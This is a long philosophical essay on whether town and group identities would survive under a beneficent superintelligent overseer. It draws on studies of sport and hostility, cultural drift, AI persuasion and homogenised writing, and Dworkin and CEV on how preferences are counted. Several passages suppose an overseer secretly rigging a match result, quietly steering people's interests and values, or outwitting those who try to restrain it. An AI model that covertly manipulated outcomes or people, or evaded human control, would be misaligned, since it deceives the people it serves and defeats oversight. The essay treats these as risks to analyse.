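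James and Orwell disagree less than they seem to. James never suggested staking a nation's honour on a match, and Orwell had nothing against hard work in a good cause. But many people have since defended sport in James's spirit, as a safe outlet for feelings that would otherwise come out in war. If they are right, competing should use up hostility, whereas on Orwell's view it gives people practice in being hostile.

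### Whether sport uses hostility up

The anthropologist Richard Sipes tested the outlet theory in 1973 by comparing ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones. If combative sports drained hostility away, they should have been more common in the peaceful societies. Sipes found them in nine of the warlike societies and only two of the peaceful ones. The sample is small, and some other feature of a society could encourage both sport and war, but the result is hard to explain if fighting in sport reduces people's need to fight elsewhere.

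Andrew Bertoli (2017) compared countries that only just qualified for the football World Cup between 1958 and 2010 with countries that only just missed. Luck accounts for much of the difference between such teams, so the tournament is probably the cause of any later difference in how their countries behave. The countries that qualified became more aggressive towards other states, as measured by the military disputes they started. Most disputes of this kind stop well short of war.

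Football seems to have had the opposite effect inside some African countries. Emilio Depetris-Chauvin, Ruben Durante and Filipe Campante (2020) used surveys that happened to be under way around more than 70 matches between 2000 and 2015. People interviewed just after their national team won were less likely to put their ethnic group first than people interviewed just before, and more likely to trust members of other groups. Countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations also had less violent conflict over the next six months than countries that narrowly missed qualifying.

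Both results could be right, since a national team gives people within a country a shared side and a foreign opponent. A joint Hill and Vale team that played a town across the river might do more for peace on the ridge than the autumn match does, though it might also worsen relations with that town.

An experiment by Matt Lowe (2021) comes closer to the case of two neighbours. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in India and randomly assigned some of them to cricket teams, which also randomised how many team-mates and opponents each player had from other castes. Men who had team-mates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste less. Having opponents from other castes generally had the reverse effect, which fits the Robbers Cave experiment, where contests between two groups of boys at a summer camp turned into raids. The league as a whole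 still reduced caste divisions, because the benefits of sharing a team outweighed the harm of playing against each other. Hill and Vale never share a team, so they have only the kind of contact that did harm in Lowe's league.

A contest may harm people who take no part in it. David Card and Gordon Dahl (2011) matched American police reports with the results of professional football games. When the local team lost a game it was expected to win easily, violence by men against their wives and girlfriends at home rose by about 10%. Losing a game that was expected to be close made little difference. An overseer could prevent the violence, but the men would still be just as angry about the loss.

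Taken at face value, these studies support Orwell more than the outlet theory. But they don't show that sport makes hostility much worse, and they all took place in a world where violence was possible. If violence were impossible, a rivalry could do harm only through people's feelings about one another and their nonviolent behavior.

### Telling a harmless rivalry from a harmful one

Most football supporters hate the other team without harming anyone. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) distinguishes this kind of loyalty from that of a closed society, whose members care mainly about each other, are ready to defend the group and its beliefs against threats, and hold those beliefs rigidly and somewhat irrationally. Football supporters can be just as defensive and irrational, but an ardent Manchester United supporter will still help a Liverpool supporter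 who has collapsed in the street, so he puts his own side first far less than members of a closed society do. Alexander contrasts him with the "ultras", fanatics for whom loyalty to a team is enough to justify violence against another team's supporters. Many groups called ultras do little worse than sing and let off flares, and on this account they would count as ordinary supporters.

Suits tells a story about another way a contest can go wrong. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, live in a backwater called Rien-à-faire (French for "nothing to do"). They once led opposing armies but bear no grudge and love going over their old campaigns. They take up sport, find its rules arbitrary and begin to cheat. A chess game becomes a contest with fast-drying glue and then an all-night brawl. They reason that the only game without artificial rules is a fight to the finish, and agree to begin one in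 the morning.

Alexander's test wouldn't have identified the generals as dangerous in time, since either of them would presumably have helped the other up if he had tripped on the way to the chessboard. They are dangerous because each wants a victory that ends the rivalry for good. Abdul agrees that a past victory is worthless unless it leads to future domination. An ordinary rival like Hill, however, wants both to beat Vale and to have Vale turn up next autumn.

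These cases suggest that a rivalry is harmless to the extent that:

1. people on each side would help someone from the other who was in trouble;
2. each side wants the other to continue, and to have some chance of winning;
3. both keep to the rules when they are losing;
4. nobody loses anything that they didn't agree to stake, and this includes people who take no part.

The match does well on this test, but the quarrel over the shrine fails because each town wants the other permanently excluded from it. The songs about the forty dead are harder to judge. *Suits’ Utopia and Human Sports* uses the term "extending" for making a match stand for something beyond the sport, as supporters do when they treat England against Argentina as a continuation of the Falklands war. Diego Maradona said that Argentina's players at the 1986 World Cup had told everyone the match had nothing to do with the war,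 but they thought of the Argentinian boys who had died there, and winning felt like revenge.

The philosopher Claudio Tamburrini has argued that Maradona's handball in that match did some good, because later games between the two countries took on a tension that overshadowed the war. The article gives two reasons to doubt this. The teams already disliked each other in 1966, when England's manager called the Argentinian players animals, and Argentina probably still regards the question of the islands as unresolved. Football may therefore not have started the hostility or reduced it.

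If a match is also about who murdered whom, the losing town goes home humiliated over its dead as well as beaten, and nobody agreed to risk that. The songs would pass the test if both towns had stopped taking them seriously, as people have with many old insults. A good way to find out would be to see whether anyone sings them on days without a match, or at a child from the other town.

An overseer would make the test harder to apply. If a Vale man collapsed in Hill's main street, the overseer would help him before anyone there could decide whether to. Hill's people might be as decent as the Manchester United supporter, or they might have stopped caring what happened to anyone from Vale, and for years nobody in either town would find out which.

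### A contest the overseer could win

An overseer could beat both towns at football, or at anything else, without trying. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius et al., 2016) considers what games a superintelligence might play with people, drawing on how adults play with children, experts with novices, and people with animals. The superintelligence could accept a severe handicap, as a strong Go player does by giving a weaker one extra stones. Or it could play as a parent does, at whatever level keeps the child interested, without wanting to win.

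Few adults would enjoy a lifetime of that. But Hill plays against Vale, and the overseer needn't take part. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players for decades, yet people still play each other and follow the champions. On Suits's account, the players decline to use the overseer's skill, an efficient means of winning, just as the climber declines to use a helicopter.

The overseer's knowledge is more of a threat to these contests than its skill at playing. Astral Codex Ten imagines weightlifting once science fully understands genes and training. A computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year, and the gold medal would go to whoever never missed a session for any reason. Team sports would stay unpredictable for longer, because chance events such as gusts of wind would still affect the result. The overseer could keep its forecasts to itself,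 and the towns could ban it from coaching either side. The review also doubts that people could still agree on what counts as an unfair advantage once they can redesign their bodies, so Hill and Vale might have to decide every summer what counts as a normal pair of legs.

A contest can matter even if nobody can get seriously hurt. Chess does, and nobody plays football in the hope of breaking a leg. Isaksen and colleagues imagine high-speed car chases in which the machine takes the wheel whenever a crash is coming, and they compare the thrill to what a small child feels when a parent pretends to be a monster. But danger may be part of what a mountaineer wants. Bostrom mentions zones where no rescue would be available. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber dying in a crevasse there shouts that he has changed his mind, and it is hard to see how a beneficent overseer could leave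 him.

Groups could ask for the same arrangement. Thirty young men from each town might want to fight in a field with no doctors and no interference. All sixty would have accepted the risks, but their parents wouldn't have, and a death would give both towns a new reason for rivalry. An overseer would have good reason to refuse them even if it allowed the lone climber.

A superintelligence might also be tempted to manage harmless contests. Isaksen and colleagues note that parents sometimes make a child practise a sport for the child's own good, and that a machine that understood people well enough could do this to adults. If people submit to games designed to improve them, they may no longer be able to tell their own values from those the machine wants them to have. If it thought an autumn match between towns kept people contented, it could quietly ensure that they never lost interest, and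 they would then be playing for its reasons as much as their own.

The superintelligence would also be tempted to change results. *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* points out that a utopia can have losers, provided that losing doesn't ruin their happiness. But a superintelligence that wished Vale well might not like to watch it lose for the tenth year running, and it could prevent the loss with a small gust of wind at the right moment. If Hill ever found out, neither town could be sure again who had really won any of their matches.

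## The view that permitted identities would still wither

Suppose the overseer bans no creed, closes no school, and lets Hill and Vale play their match every autumn for as long as they like. Pessimists think the towns' identities could still lose most of their substance without anyone doing anything wrong. People would live at the overseer's discretion and need their neighbours less. Customs would continue after they had stopped serving their purpose, and everyone would slowly come to talk and think alike. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of them could be true even if a town's identity did quite well.

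### Living at a kind master's discretion

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if computers ever got control, they might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this luck wouldn't help people much, because even a kind owner is still a pet's master.

He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of the republican view that domination alone makes people unfree. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to respect the weaker party's interests as the weaker party sees them. A democratic government interferes with people all the time, but they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort,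 overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow an overseer. It would dominate Hill even if it never interfered there, because only its own good will would hold it back.

Sparrow is writing about humanity as a whole, but his argument applies especially to peoples who once governed themselves. Their national holiday may mark the day they stopped needing someone else's permission to do so. Under an overseer, their parliament could still pass laws, but each law would stand only because the overseer allowed it. Britain ran much of India this way. Several hundred princes kept their thrones and ceremonies, but a British official could overrule them on important matters.

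Other identities would lose less. If Hill has always been ruled from a distant capital, the superintelligence only replaces one ruler with another, probably a better one. A devout woman in Vale already believes she lives at God's discretion and doesn't feel degraded by it, though she may object to a machine having that power over her.

A dominated people also doesn't necessarily stop being a people. The Poles had no state of their own for most of the nineteenth century and stayed Polish. But they had three empires to resist, and a kind master gives people nothing to resist. Sparrow thinks people might instead pander to the AI, as dogs and cats do to their owners, in case it turned against them. Hill's council would then draft every by-law with the overseer's possible reaction in mind, which is poor self-government even if the overseer never objects.

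Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) presents both sides of this argument. Alien Overlords take charge of Earth and end war. The leader of the opposition complains to the head of the United Nations that the Overlords have taken away people's liberty, and begins to say that man does not live by bread alone. The UN head replies that this is the first age in which everyone could be sure of the bread. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the bargain, but he wants them to see what they would be giving up.

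### Tying the overseer's hands

A defender of the overseer can reply that people could build it with limits it can't cross, or could keep control of it and use it as a civil service, which carries out decisions but doesn't make them.

Sparrow thinks human control would fail, since writers on superintelligence generally expect it to outwit anyone who tries to restrain it. A machine that is certain never to want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy him either, because it still could if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if the machine *couldn't* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine. He also points out that a machine with fixed motives would keep serving a fixed idea of people's interests even after the people had changed.

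This standard may be too strict. If Hill is unfree because the overseer could crush it, then Hill was never free, because its neighbours could always have joined together to crush it. A republican will reply that the neighbours would first have to agree, whereas the overseer can act alone. That is a real difference, but it makes freedom depend on how hard it is for a power to turn on people. By that measure, people would be fairly free under an overseer whose builders had made it extremely hard for it to turn on them. Binding limits on the overseer are therefore the better reply to Sparrow, if anyone can make such limits effective.

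Human control over a superintelligence might work and still be useless. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that control works perfectly and asks how much it would help creatures as far below their servant as ants are below us. He answers with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop a medicine, and many colonies collapse. In another, the things ants care about most are "sacred concepts" that the humans may not alter. The humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the Ant Hill and never move or change it, although the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.

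A limit that protected Hill's faith and dialect would work like a sacred concept. Someone would have to write down what the faith and dialect were on the day the limit took effect, but no town's customs stay the same for fifty years. It would be better to protect only Hill's power to decide such things for itself, roughly as a constitution does. But then Hill could still lose its identity through its own decisions.

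Conitzer allows that the gap between AI and people might end up much smaller than the gap between people and ants. People could then, with effort and help, still usefully weigh in on what AI did, and "human control" would mean more than approving something nobody understood.

### Neighbours nobody needs

A Hill farmer has practical reasons to stay on good terms with Hill. His neighbours help with the harvest, lend him money after a bad year, and will carry his coffin. An overseer could do all of this more reliably.

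Clarke's novel shows where that might lead. After decades of peace and plenty under the Overlords, the old names of countries survive as little more than postal addresses, and everybody speaks English. People are healthy, well travelled and well entertained, but they produce hardly any important art, which Clarke puts down to the end of conflict. The Overlords allow art, and they don't interfere when some people set up an island colony to revive it.

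The novel is a messier thought experiment than its reputation suggests. Its religions die out because the Overlords lend historians a device that shows the past and discredits them, not because life becomes comfortable. The Overlords also aren't beneficent in quite the sense at issue here, since they serve a greater power that wants humanity's children. And Clarke simply decided that art would fade. But he does make it easy to picture a loss with no villain, and to notice that one may not mind all of it, since most readers probably miss the art more than the borders.

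There is a more general argument for the same result. People learn to keep promises, resent cheats and remember who stood by them because they live among others of roughly equal power who might let them down. A Hill man shows loyalty when he hides his neighbour from soldiers. If soldiers can never come, and the overseer would notice any betrayal before it did harm, his neighbour has very little need of his loyalty. This safety may be well worth the loss, and people who had to hide from soldiers would certainly choose it, but they would still lose something that people value in belonging to a group.

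Some ties don't depend on usefulness. People visit grandparents who can no longer do anything for them, and they care about matches where only the score is at stake. Communities can also decline help. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, believe a community should look after its own, and in the 1960s they won an exemption from the American state pension system on those grounds. An overseer could similarly let Hill decline all help except rescue. A widow whose neighbours brought her soup would still know that she could get better soup by asking the overseer. But most young Amish people stay in their communities even though they know about life in the nearby town.

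So if people no longer needed their groups, the groups probably wouldn't all weaken equally. A strict, demanding community might hold together, while an easygoing one, whose members never quite decided to belong, would lose them without anyone noticing.

### Cultures that can't fail

The economist Robin Hanson, who also objected to Yudkowsky's proposal, thinks cultures have already started to go wrong in a world that is merely rich and fairly peaceful. In *Our Big Oops* he compares humanity to a driver, who stays on the road only if he can see and steer fast enough for his speed. Cultures adapt through selection, as groups whose habits work badly disappear and better habits spread. Selection requires enough variety and enough hard tests to keep up with a changing environment and the aimless drift of customs.

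Hanson thinks conditions were good for cultural selection three hundred years ago. The environment changed slowly, as the population took about a thousand years to double. War, famine and disease constantly tested hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and when one went astray, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then a few hundred national cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and a single culture of the world's elites now dominates those. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. People admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms will last. Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main test left.

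Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as how many children a respectable couple has. He doesn't mean that everything has stopped evolving, since firms and inventors try things and drop the failures faster than ever. A Hill household can change its bread recipe by itself, so bread is hardly culture in his sense. The world could keep all its breads and costumes and still have only one culture if everybody held the same views about work, marriage and status. Hanson defines an emptied identity more exactly than most pessimists do.

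Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline if present trends continue. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and he thinks they would come to dominate within a few centuries. The arithmetic is right if that rate holds, since a group of one million would pass eight billion in 260 years. Hanson then expects these groups to become rich and peaceful, and to drift in turn.

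His evidence is thin for such a large claim. He doesn't measure how different the peasant cultures were or how alike people are now, and several of the symptoms he cites, such as over-regulation and rising mental illness, could have other causes. Low fertility is his strongest example, as he seems to recognise.

An overseer would remove most of the remaining tests by ending famine and war and by stepping in when a community was failing, before anyone got hurt. But Hanson worries about adaptation partly because badly adapted lineages disappear, and under a beneficent overseer they needn't. Hill could run its affairs foolishly for a thousand years and survive. Its customs would drift as languages do, and nobody thinks English has withered because it has changed so much since Chaucer.

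Drift reduces variety only if everyone drifts the same way, and Hanson thinks some of the drift is predictable. In his account, farming cultures trained people out of habits that came naturally to foragers, and people return to those habits as the pressure eases. They travel more, work less, have more sexual partners, and have less religion and war. If he is right, Hill and Vale could come to live the same way without either town copying the other.

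### Whether anybody has to suffer

Selection requires some cultures to become rarer. Their members can die, have fewer children, or leave and copy the neighbours, and only dying has to involve much suffering. *Cultural Evolution*, a paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a theory in which cultures changed in all these ways, as parents passed on traits suited to their surroundings, groups borrowed from one another, and some traits spread because they favoured survival and reproduction. If Vale's wells work better than Hill's, Hill can copy them before anyone dies. Nozick's utopias would compete in much this way.

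Hanson's answer begins with the premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same goes for cultures, according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024. Copying across borders tends to merge cultures, which leaves fewer of them to compete. People also copy whoever has status, and Hanson thinks the markers of status have drifted too. A custom that is delightful to join can still harm the people who keep it for a century.

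This is a fair point about popularity, which would be nearly the only test left in a world where failure did no harm. But peasants learned that a custom was ruinous when people died, and a superintelligence could warn people beforehand. Hill might ignore the warning, but it would still have learned what people used to learn from famine, with far less suffering.

Competition doesn't always destroy variety, either. Plankton compete fiercely for the same light and nutrients in water that looks much the same everywhere, yet a huge number of species coexist there. No species can be good at everything, because energy used for one ability isn't available for another. Each species also creates openings for others, and rivals and predators evolve to exploit a very successful one, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

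Some people therefore hope for a world of many competing AIs rather than a single overseer. If no AI could defeat all the others combined, each would have reasons to specialise, keep its agreements, and join forces against any that grew too strong. Hill might find such a world less humiliating, since it could play one AI off against another. It would also be less safe, because AIs competing hard might have no time to protect Vale. The AIs might also eventually merge into one, if joining the biggest bloc was always to their advantage.

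Anyone who wants both the safety of a single overseer and the benefits of competition has to ask the overseer to stage the competition. Hanson considers two possible ways to do this. One is to split the world into many small, insular groups. This would greatly reduce innovation and be hard to enforce, though an overseer could manage the enforcement. The other is to bring back poverty, war and disease, at what Hanson calls "obviously severe costs". He isn't confident that either would be enough.

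"Alpha Ralpha Boulevard" (1961), a story by the political scientist Paul Linebarger under the pen name Cordwainer Smith, is set in a far future where the Instrumentality, a class of human lords, has made life so safe and perfect that people are close to suicide. The lords decide to restore the old nations, languages and troubles. They release cholera in Tasmania, and the Tasmanians dance in the streets because nobody is protecting them any more. The narrator, Paul, is made French at a hospital.

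Paul is delighted. Virginia, who has also become French, loves him but worries that the lords may have arranged her love along with her nationality. She goes to consult an ancient machine that is supposed to know such things, and she dies on the journey.

As Virginia has noticed, she is French because the lords decided on it, and they could decide otherwise. Bringing back the nation has not made her less dependent on them, and the same would be true of any identity an overseer restores on purpose. Her grandchildren might mind less, since nobody chooses the nation they are born into. The cholera is harder to defend. The Tasmanians are dancing because they have only ever known safety, and the first parents to bury a child will presumably stop. A beneficent overseer could let adults take some risks if they asked to, but it could hardly infect a town to strengthen the survivors' sense of belonging.

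Competition does need losers, then, and they probably have to mind losing. They can lose members, prestige or the match. It is hard to think of a benefit the towns would get from losing children that an overseer couldn't provide more gently.

### How advice makes people alike

A culture can also fade because its members talk every day to the same adviser as everyone else. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, sorts possible futures by how well cultures pass themselves on and how easily people and ideas cross between them. A strong culture traps its members if borders are closed, while one culture takes over everywhere if borders are open and cultures are weak. Ramsahoye hopes for strong cultures with fairly open borders. One danger he lists is an AI that gradually steers what a population thinks and values while people feel they are choosing freely.

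Current AI systems do something a little like this to people's writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now more than two years old, gave a randomly selected group of the writers suggestions as they typed.

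The suggestions made Indian and American pieces on the same topic more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure where identical texts score 1, and the Indian writers moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails to the boss, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, when random guessing would be right about half the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

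The content changed too. One Indian who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while one who had the model's help wrote about gifts, "happiness and warmth". But although the model's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, about the same share of Indians chose it with suggestions (five of 36) as without them (three of 24). The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people's style changes before their loyalties do.

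He might not be if he talked to the machine for thirty years. The experiment lasted one sitting, and nobody checked how the Indian participants wrote the following week.

Persuasion is a more direct threat to what people believe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions. Debaters who then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten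 them still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared too. Opinions on British policy are also much easier to shift than a person's sense of who she is, and the persuaders were all strangers. A Hill woman's mother might be more persuasive than any debater. But an overseer would no longer be a stranger after the first few years, and nobody has yet tested whether hundreds of such conversations have a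 cumulative effect.

We can't learn much from either experiment about a superintelligence that wanted to leave people's identities alone. GPT-4o suggested Christmas and pizza because it started from Western defaults, and in the researchers' trials it switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. An overseer would know from the start that it was talking to someone from Hill. The persuaders in the other study were instructed to persuade, and they did it by packing about 37 checkable claims into a conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An overseer could say less, speak more slowly, and withhold its opinions about the shrine.

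People might not be able to tell whether it was keeping to this. In the persuasion study, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

Groups can also grow alike despite good intentions. Suppose parents in both towns ask the overseer how to help a shy child, and the best advice is the same for both. They take it, it works, and within two generations Hill and Vale raise children the same way, though their methods were once quite different. The overseer could avoid this by giving one town worse advice, or by giving each town whichever good advice best suits its traditions. The second is kinder, but it makes the overseer the judge of what those traditions are and how far apart the towns should stay. Much good advice concerns means rather than ends, so the towns could share a cure for croup and still disagree about the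 prophet. Means and ends are harder to separate in raising children. The Hill way of calming a shy child may be to tell her about the forty dead, so a mother who asks for a better way may stop passing on that story.

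## Identities that make claims on outsiders

The people of Hill and Vale can have much of what they want without burdening anyone else. They can bake their bread, keep their feasts and bury their dead for as long as they like. But many identities also include demands on other people. A faith may require its members to convert everyone, and a nation may claim land where another nation lives. A people that once lost a war may feel it can't regain its pride until it has humbled the winner. Hill and Vale each want the other out of the shrine, so an overseer that wishes both towns well can't give both what they want.

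### Wishes about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that governments should ignore such claims on outsiders when working out what would benefit everyone. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he wanted to count only people's personal preferences, about their own lives, because counting their external preferences, about other people's lives, would be double counting. Suppose a Hill man and a Vale man want the same hour at the shrine equally badly, and the Hill man's neighbour wants him to have it. If the neighbour's wish counts, the Vale man loses two to one, although he has as much at stake.

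Dworkin developed the argument in a 1976 essay on race and law schools in The New York Review of Books. The University of Texas had rejected a Black applicant named Sweatt in 1945 because state law allowed it to admit only whites. Dworkin imagined an admissions committee with no prejudice of its own that reached the same decision by adding up costs and benefits. Law firms would lose clients if they hired Black lawyers, and former students would give less money to a school that admitted Black students. The total might favour keeping Sweatt out, but only because so many people wanted Black people to have less.

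Dworkin thought the committee was wrong because it failed to treat Sweatt as an equal. Treating people as equals doesn't require giving them the same share. If one child is dying of a disease that makes another merely uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine isn't showing them equal concern. So an overseer could give Vale fewer days at the shrine if Vale's people cared less about going, but not because Hill disliked them.

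Leaving out external preferences can change the answer. Suppose worshipping at the shrine is worth 6 to each town, and keeping the other town out is worth 4. Sharing the shrine gives a total of 12. Giving it to one town gives 10 to that town and nothing to the other. Locking both towns out gives a total of 8, because each still has the satisfaction of the other's absence. Sharing therefore has the highest total. But if keeping the other town out is worth 8, sharing still gives 12, sole possession gives 14, and locking both towns out gives 16. An overseer that counted every wish would then close a shrine that both towns revere. If it counted only the wish to worship, it would choose sharing in both cases.

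The same problem can threaten a group's existence. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a small minority is present. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total satisfaction, might have to remove the minority. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that the case was unrealistic, because not even the Nazis wanted Jews gone intensely enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang answers that weaker preferences are sufficient if enough people hold them. If expulsion takes 1,000 units of welfare from each Vale person and gives 1 unit to each hostile outsider, then 1,001 such outsiders for each Vale person are enough. Such a ratio may be rare within a country, but an overseer would be adding up the wishes of the whole world, which has more than a million people for every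 inhabitant of a town of 5,000.

It can be hard to tell which preferences are external. A Hill innkeeper who turns away pilgrims from Vale may bear them no ill will and only want to keep his other guests, who dislike them. His wish is about his own income, but it depends on his guests' dislike of the pilgrims. Someone may also want to live in a town where everybody keeps the fast, which is a wish about both her own life and everybody else's. An overseer could read minds better than any court, but it would still have to decide how much of such a wish to count.

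### What the missionary loses

A reader named Michael Winger objected in The New York Review of Books that charity and welfare programmes depend on external preferences too. Dworkin replied that he did not object to such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected to treating their popularity as a reason for a policy. A welfare programme might be right because it gives people more of what they want for themselves, or because fairness requires it. Either way, it would be just as right in a country where most people opposed it.

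For some believers, external preferences include nearly everything they care about. A Hill missionary may have given up marriage, comfort and most of his sleep to save Vale from damnation. An overseer that counted only what he wanted for himself would try to make him more comfortable and disregard his main aim, which is Vale's salvation.

The missionary thinks Vale should convert because his creed is true, not because he would like it to. He might even find it insulting if a machine recorded Vale's salvation as a preference of his with a strength of 4. Dworkin's reply to Winger would let him argue that the creed is true. But the overseer would then have to judge his argument, and if it found the argument bad, he would have no influence left, whereas a system that gave each person one vote would still give a million missionaries a million votes.

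This seems fair when the missionary's wish conflicts with what people in Vale want for their own lives, because they take their creed as seriously as he takes his, but it seems too strict when nobody in Vale minds. If old people in Hill want the dialect to outlive them and the young are happy to learn it, an overseer has no obvious reason to ignore the old people's wish just because it concerns others. A better rule might let wishes about other people count unless they conflict with those people's reasonable wishes about themselves. The overseer would still have to decide which wishes are reasonable.

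### Whether people would agree to leave one another alone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't exclude external preferences at the start. Its defenders hope that the worst ones will fail to win agreement. One defender argued online that people would very likely agree on non-interference because it is much less controversial than, say, redesigning the human body. Those who wanted to redesign themselves could do so, and the rest could decline.

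A critic answered that many people reject non-interference, by his rough guess tens of percent of the world's population. Some religious people want to force others to convert, because they believe God commands it or because they want to save them from hell. Other people want to keep women or a minority subordinate, or want laws to stop anybody from redesigning themselves. The critic asked why their wiser selves should give up these aims. He also asked whether the defender, who expected other people's values to move towards his own, expected as many of his own values to be overturned. The critic argued that if the defender was so sure of the result, he should be willing to write non-interference into the machine from the start.

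The critic had no survey to support his guess, and wanting everyone to convert is different from wanting to force them. But he asked a good question about whose values would change. The defender also suggested extrapolating the wishes of only a small, trusted team, which would include respect for everyone else. The critic agreed that this would be safer for people like the two of them, but pointed out that the defender could consider it safer only if he feared what the rest of humanity would want, and he had just said he didn't.

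In an example from a similar discussion, one man wants everyone to be Jewish, another wants everyone to be Muslim, and a third is happily secular. A machine that acted only where their wishes agreed would convert nobody. All three could live as they liked, but only the third would have everything he wanted. The other two might reasonably object that a supposedly neutral procedure had adopted the third man's view of religion. The best answer is that each man has the same authority over his own life, and the first two lose more only because they also asked for authority over the others. This justifies the result but doesn't reduce their loss.

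Agreement may also favour people who would let others be harmed. In a scenario that Yudkowsky called "a real possibility", the selfish 80% he worried about pass a rule that harms none of them, for instance one that lets anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them. Only the nicer 20% object, and the 80% might then exclude them from later votes or make sure that they grow up selfish too.

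Yudkowsky refused to rule this outcome out by giving the programmers more control, because he thought programmers who steered the result would be taking over the world. They could, however, switch the machine off before the final decision and start again with a different group, such as an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts, because with sixteen they would just be picking an answer they liked.

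A majority can threaten a small people without being cruel. Christians and Muslims together make up more than half of humankind, and many of them believe that everyone would be better off sharing their faith. The disagreement between the two religions over which faith everyone should share helps smaller faiths.

### Four ways to settle the shrine

The overseer could find a principle that both towns accept and still not settle the quarrel. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks that he should own the world. To deal with people like Dennis, Yudkowsky would delete the speaker's own name from any advice before reading it. Without the names, Hill's demand is that one town should have the shrine and the other should stay out. Vale would gladly agree to that, so the towns would still need a procedure for deciding which of them gets the shrine.

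**A majority vote** between the two towns would favour the larger one. If Hill has 15,000 people and Vale has 5,000, Hill gets the shrine to itself and Vale's people can no longer pray there. If the whole world votes, almost none of the voters will have a stake in the result. They might choose to share the shrine because that sounds fair, or to turn it into a museum because they would like to visit it as tourists.

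CEV's blocking rule makes it easier to stop something than to bring it about. Suppose people from both towns now visit the shrine. Any plan by one town to lock the other out would meet strong opposition, so both would keep their access. But if Hill already has a wall around the shrine and the only key, Vale is the one asking for a change, and Hill can oppose it. The rule may therefore favour whoever held the shrine when the machine started, unless the machine treats the wall itself as something to be stopped. Yudkowsky said that the machine's starting instructions wouldn't mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine, and they presumably wouldn't mention the shrine either.

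**Bargaining with side payments** lets one town buy what it wants from the other. Suppose Vale's people value their own worship at 6 and no longer care whether Hill comes, but Hill would still pay up to 8 to keep them away. If Vale has a right to enter, Hill can pay it 7 to stay out, and each town gains 1. If Hill owns the shrine, Vale would have to pay at least 8 to get in but will offer no more than 6, so it gets neither the shrine nor the money. Who gets paid depends on the starting rights, and the overseer can't use bargaining to work out what those rights should be.

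Bargaining can also satisfy the external preferences that Dworkin would ignore. Chang discusses a puzzle from the economist Amartya Sen about the right to read a book that others disapprove of, which also applies to Hill and Vale. Suppose someone has written a filthy novel about the prophet. A devout Hill man would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt a boy from Vale. The boy would enjoy reading it, but he would be even happier if the Hill man had to read it. If each controls only his own reading, the boy reads the book and the man doesn't. Yet both would prefer that the man read it and the boy didn't.

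Sen thought such cases showed that personal rights can lead to results that everybody involved would rather avoid. Chang replies that people should be able to trade their rights away, so the man and the boy may make a deal. Chang would ignore malicious preferences when people's interests conflict, but would let a unanimous agreement stand. That is harder to apply to two towns than to two people, because towns are rarely unanimous. A Vale widow who prays at the shrine every week may refuse any price, and it isn't clear that her neighbours can sell her right along with their own.

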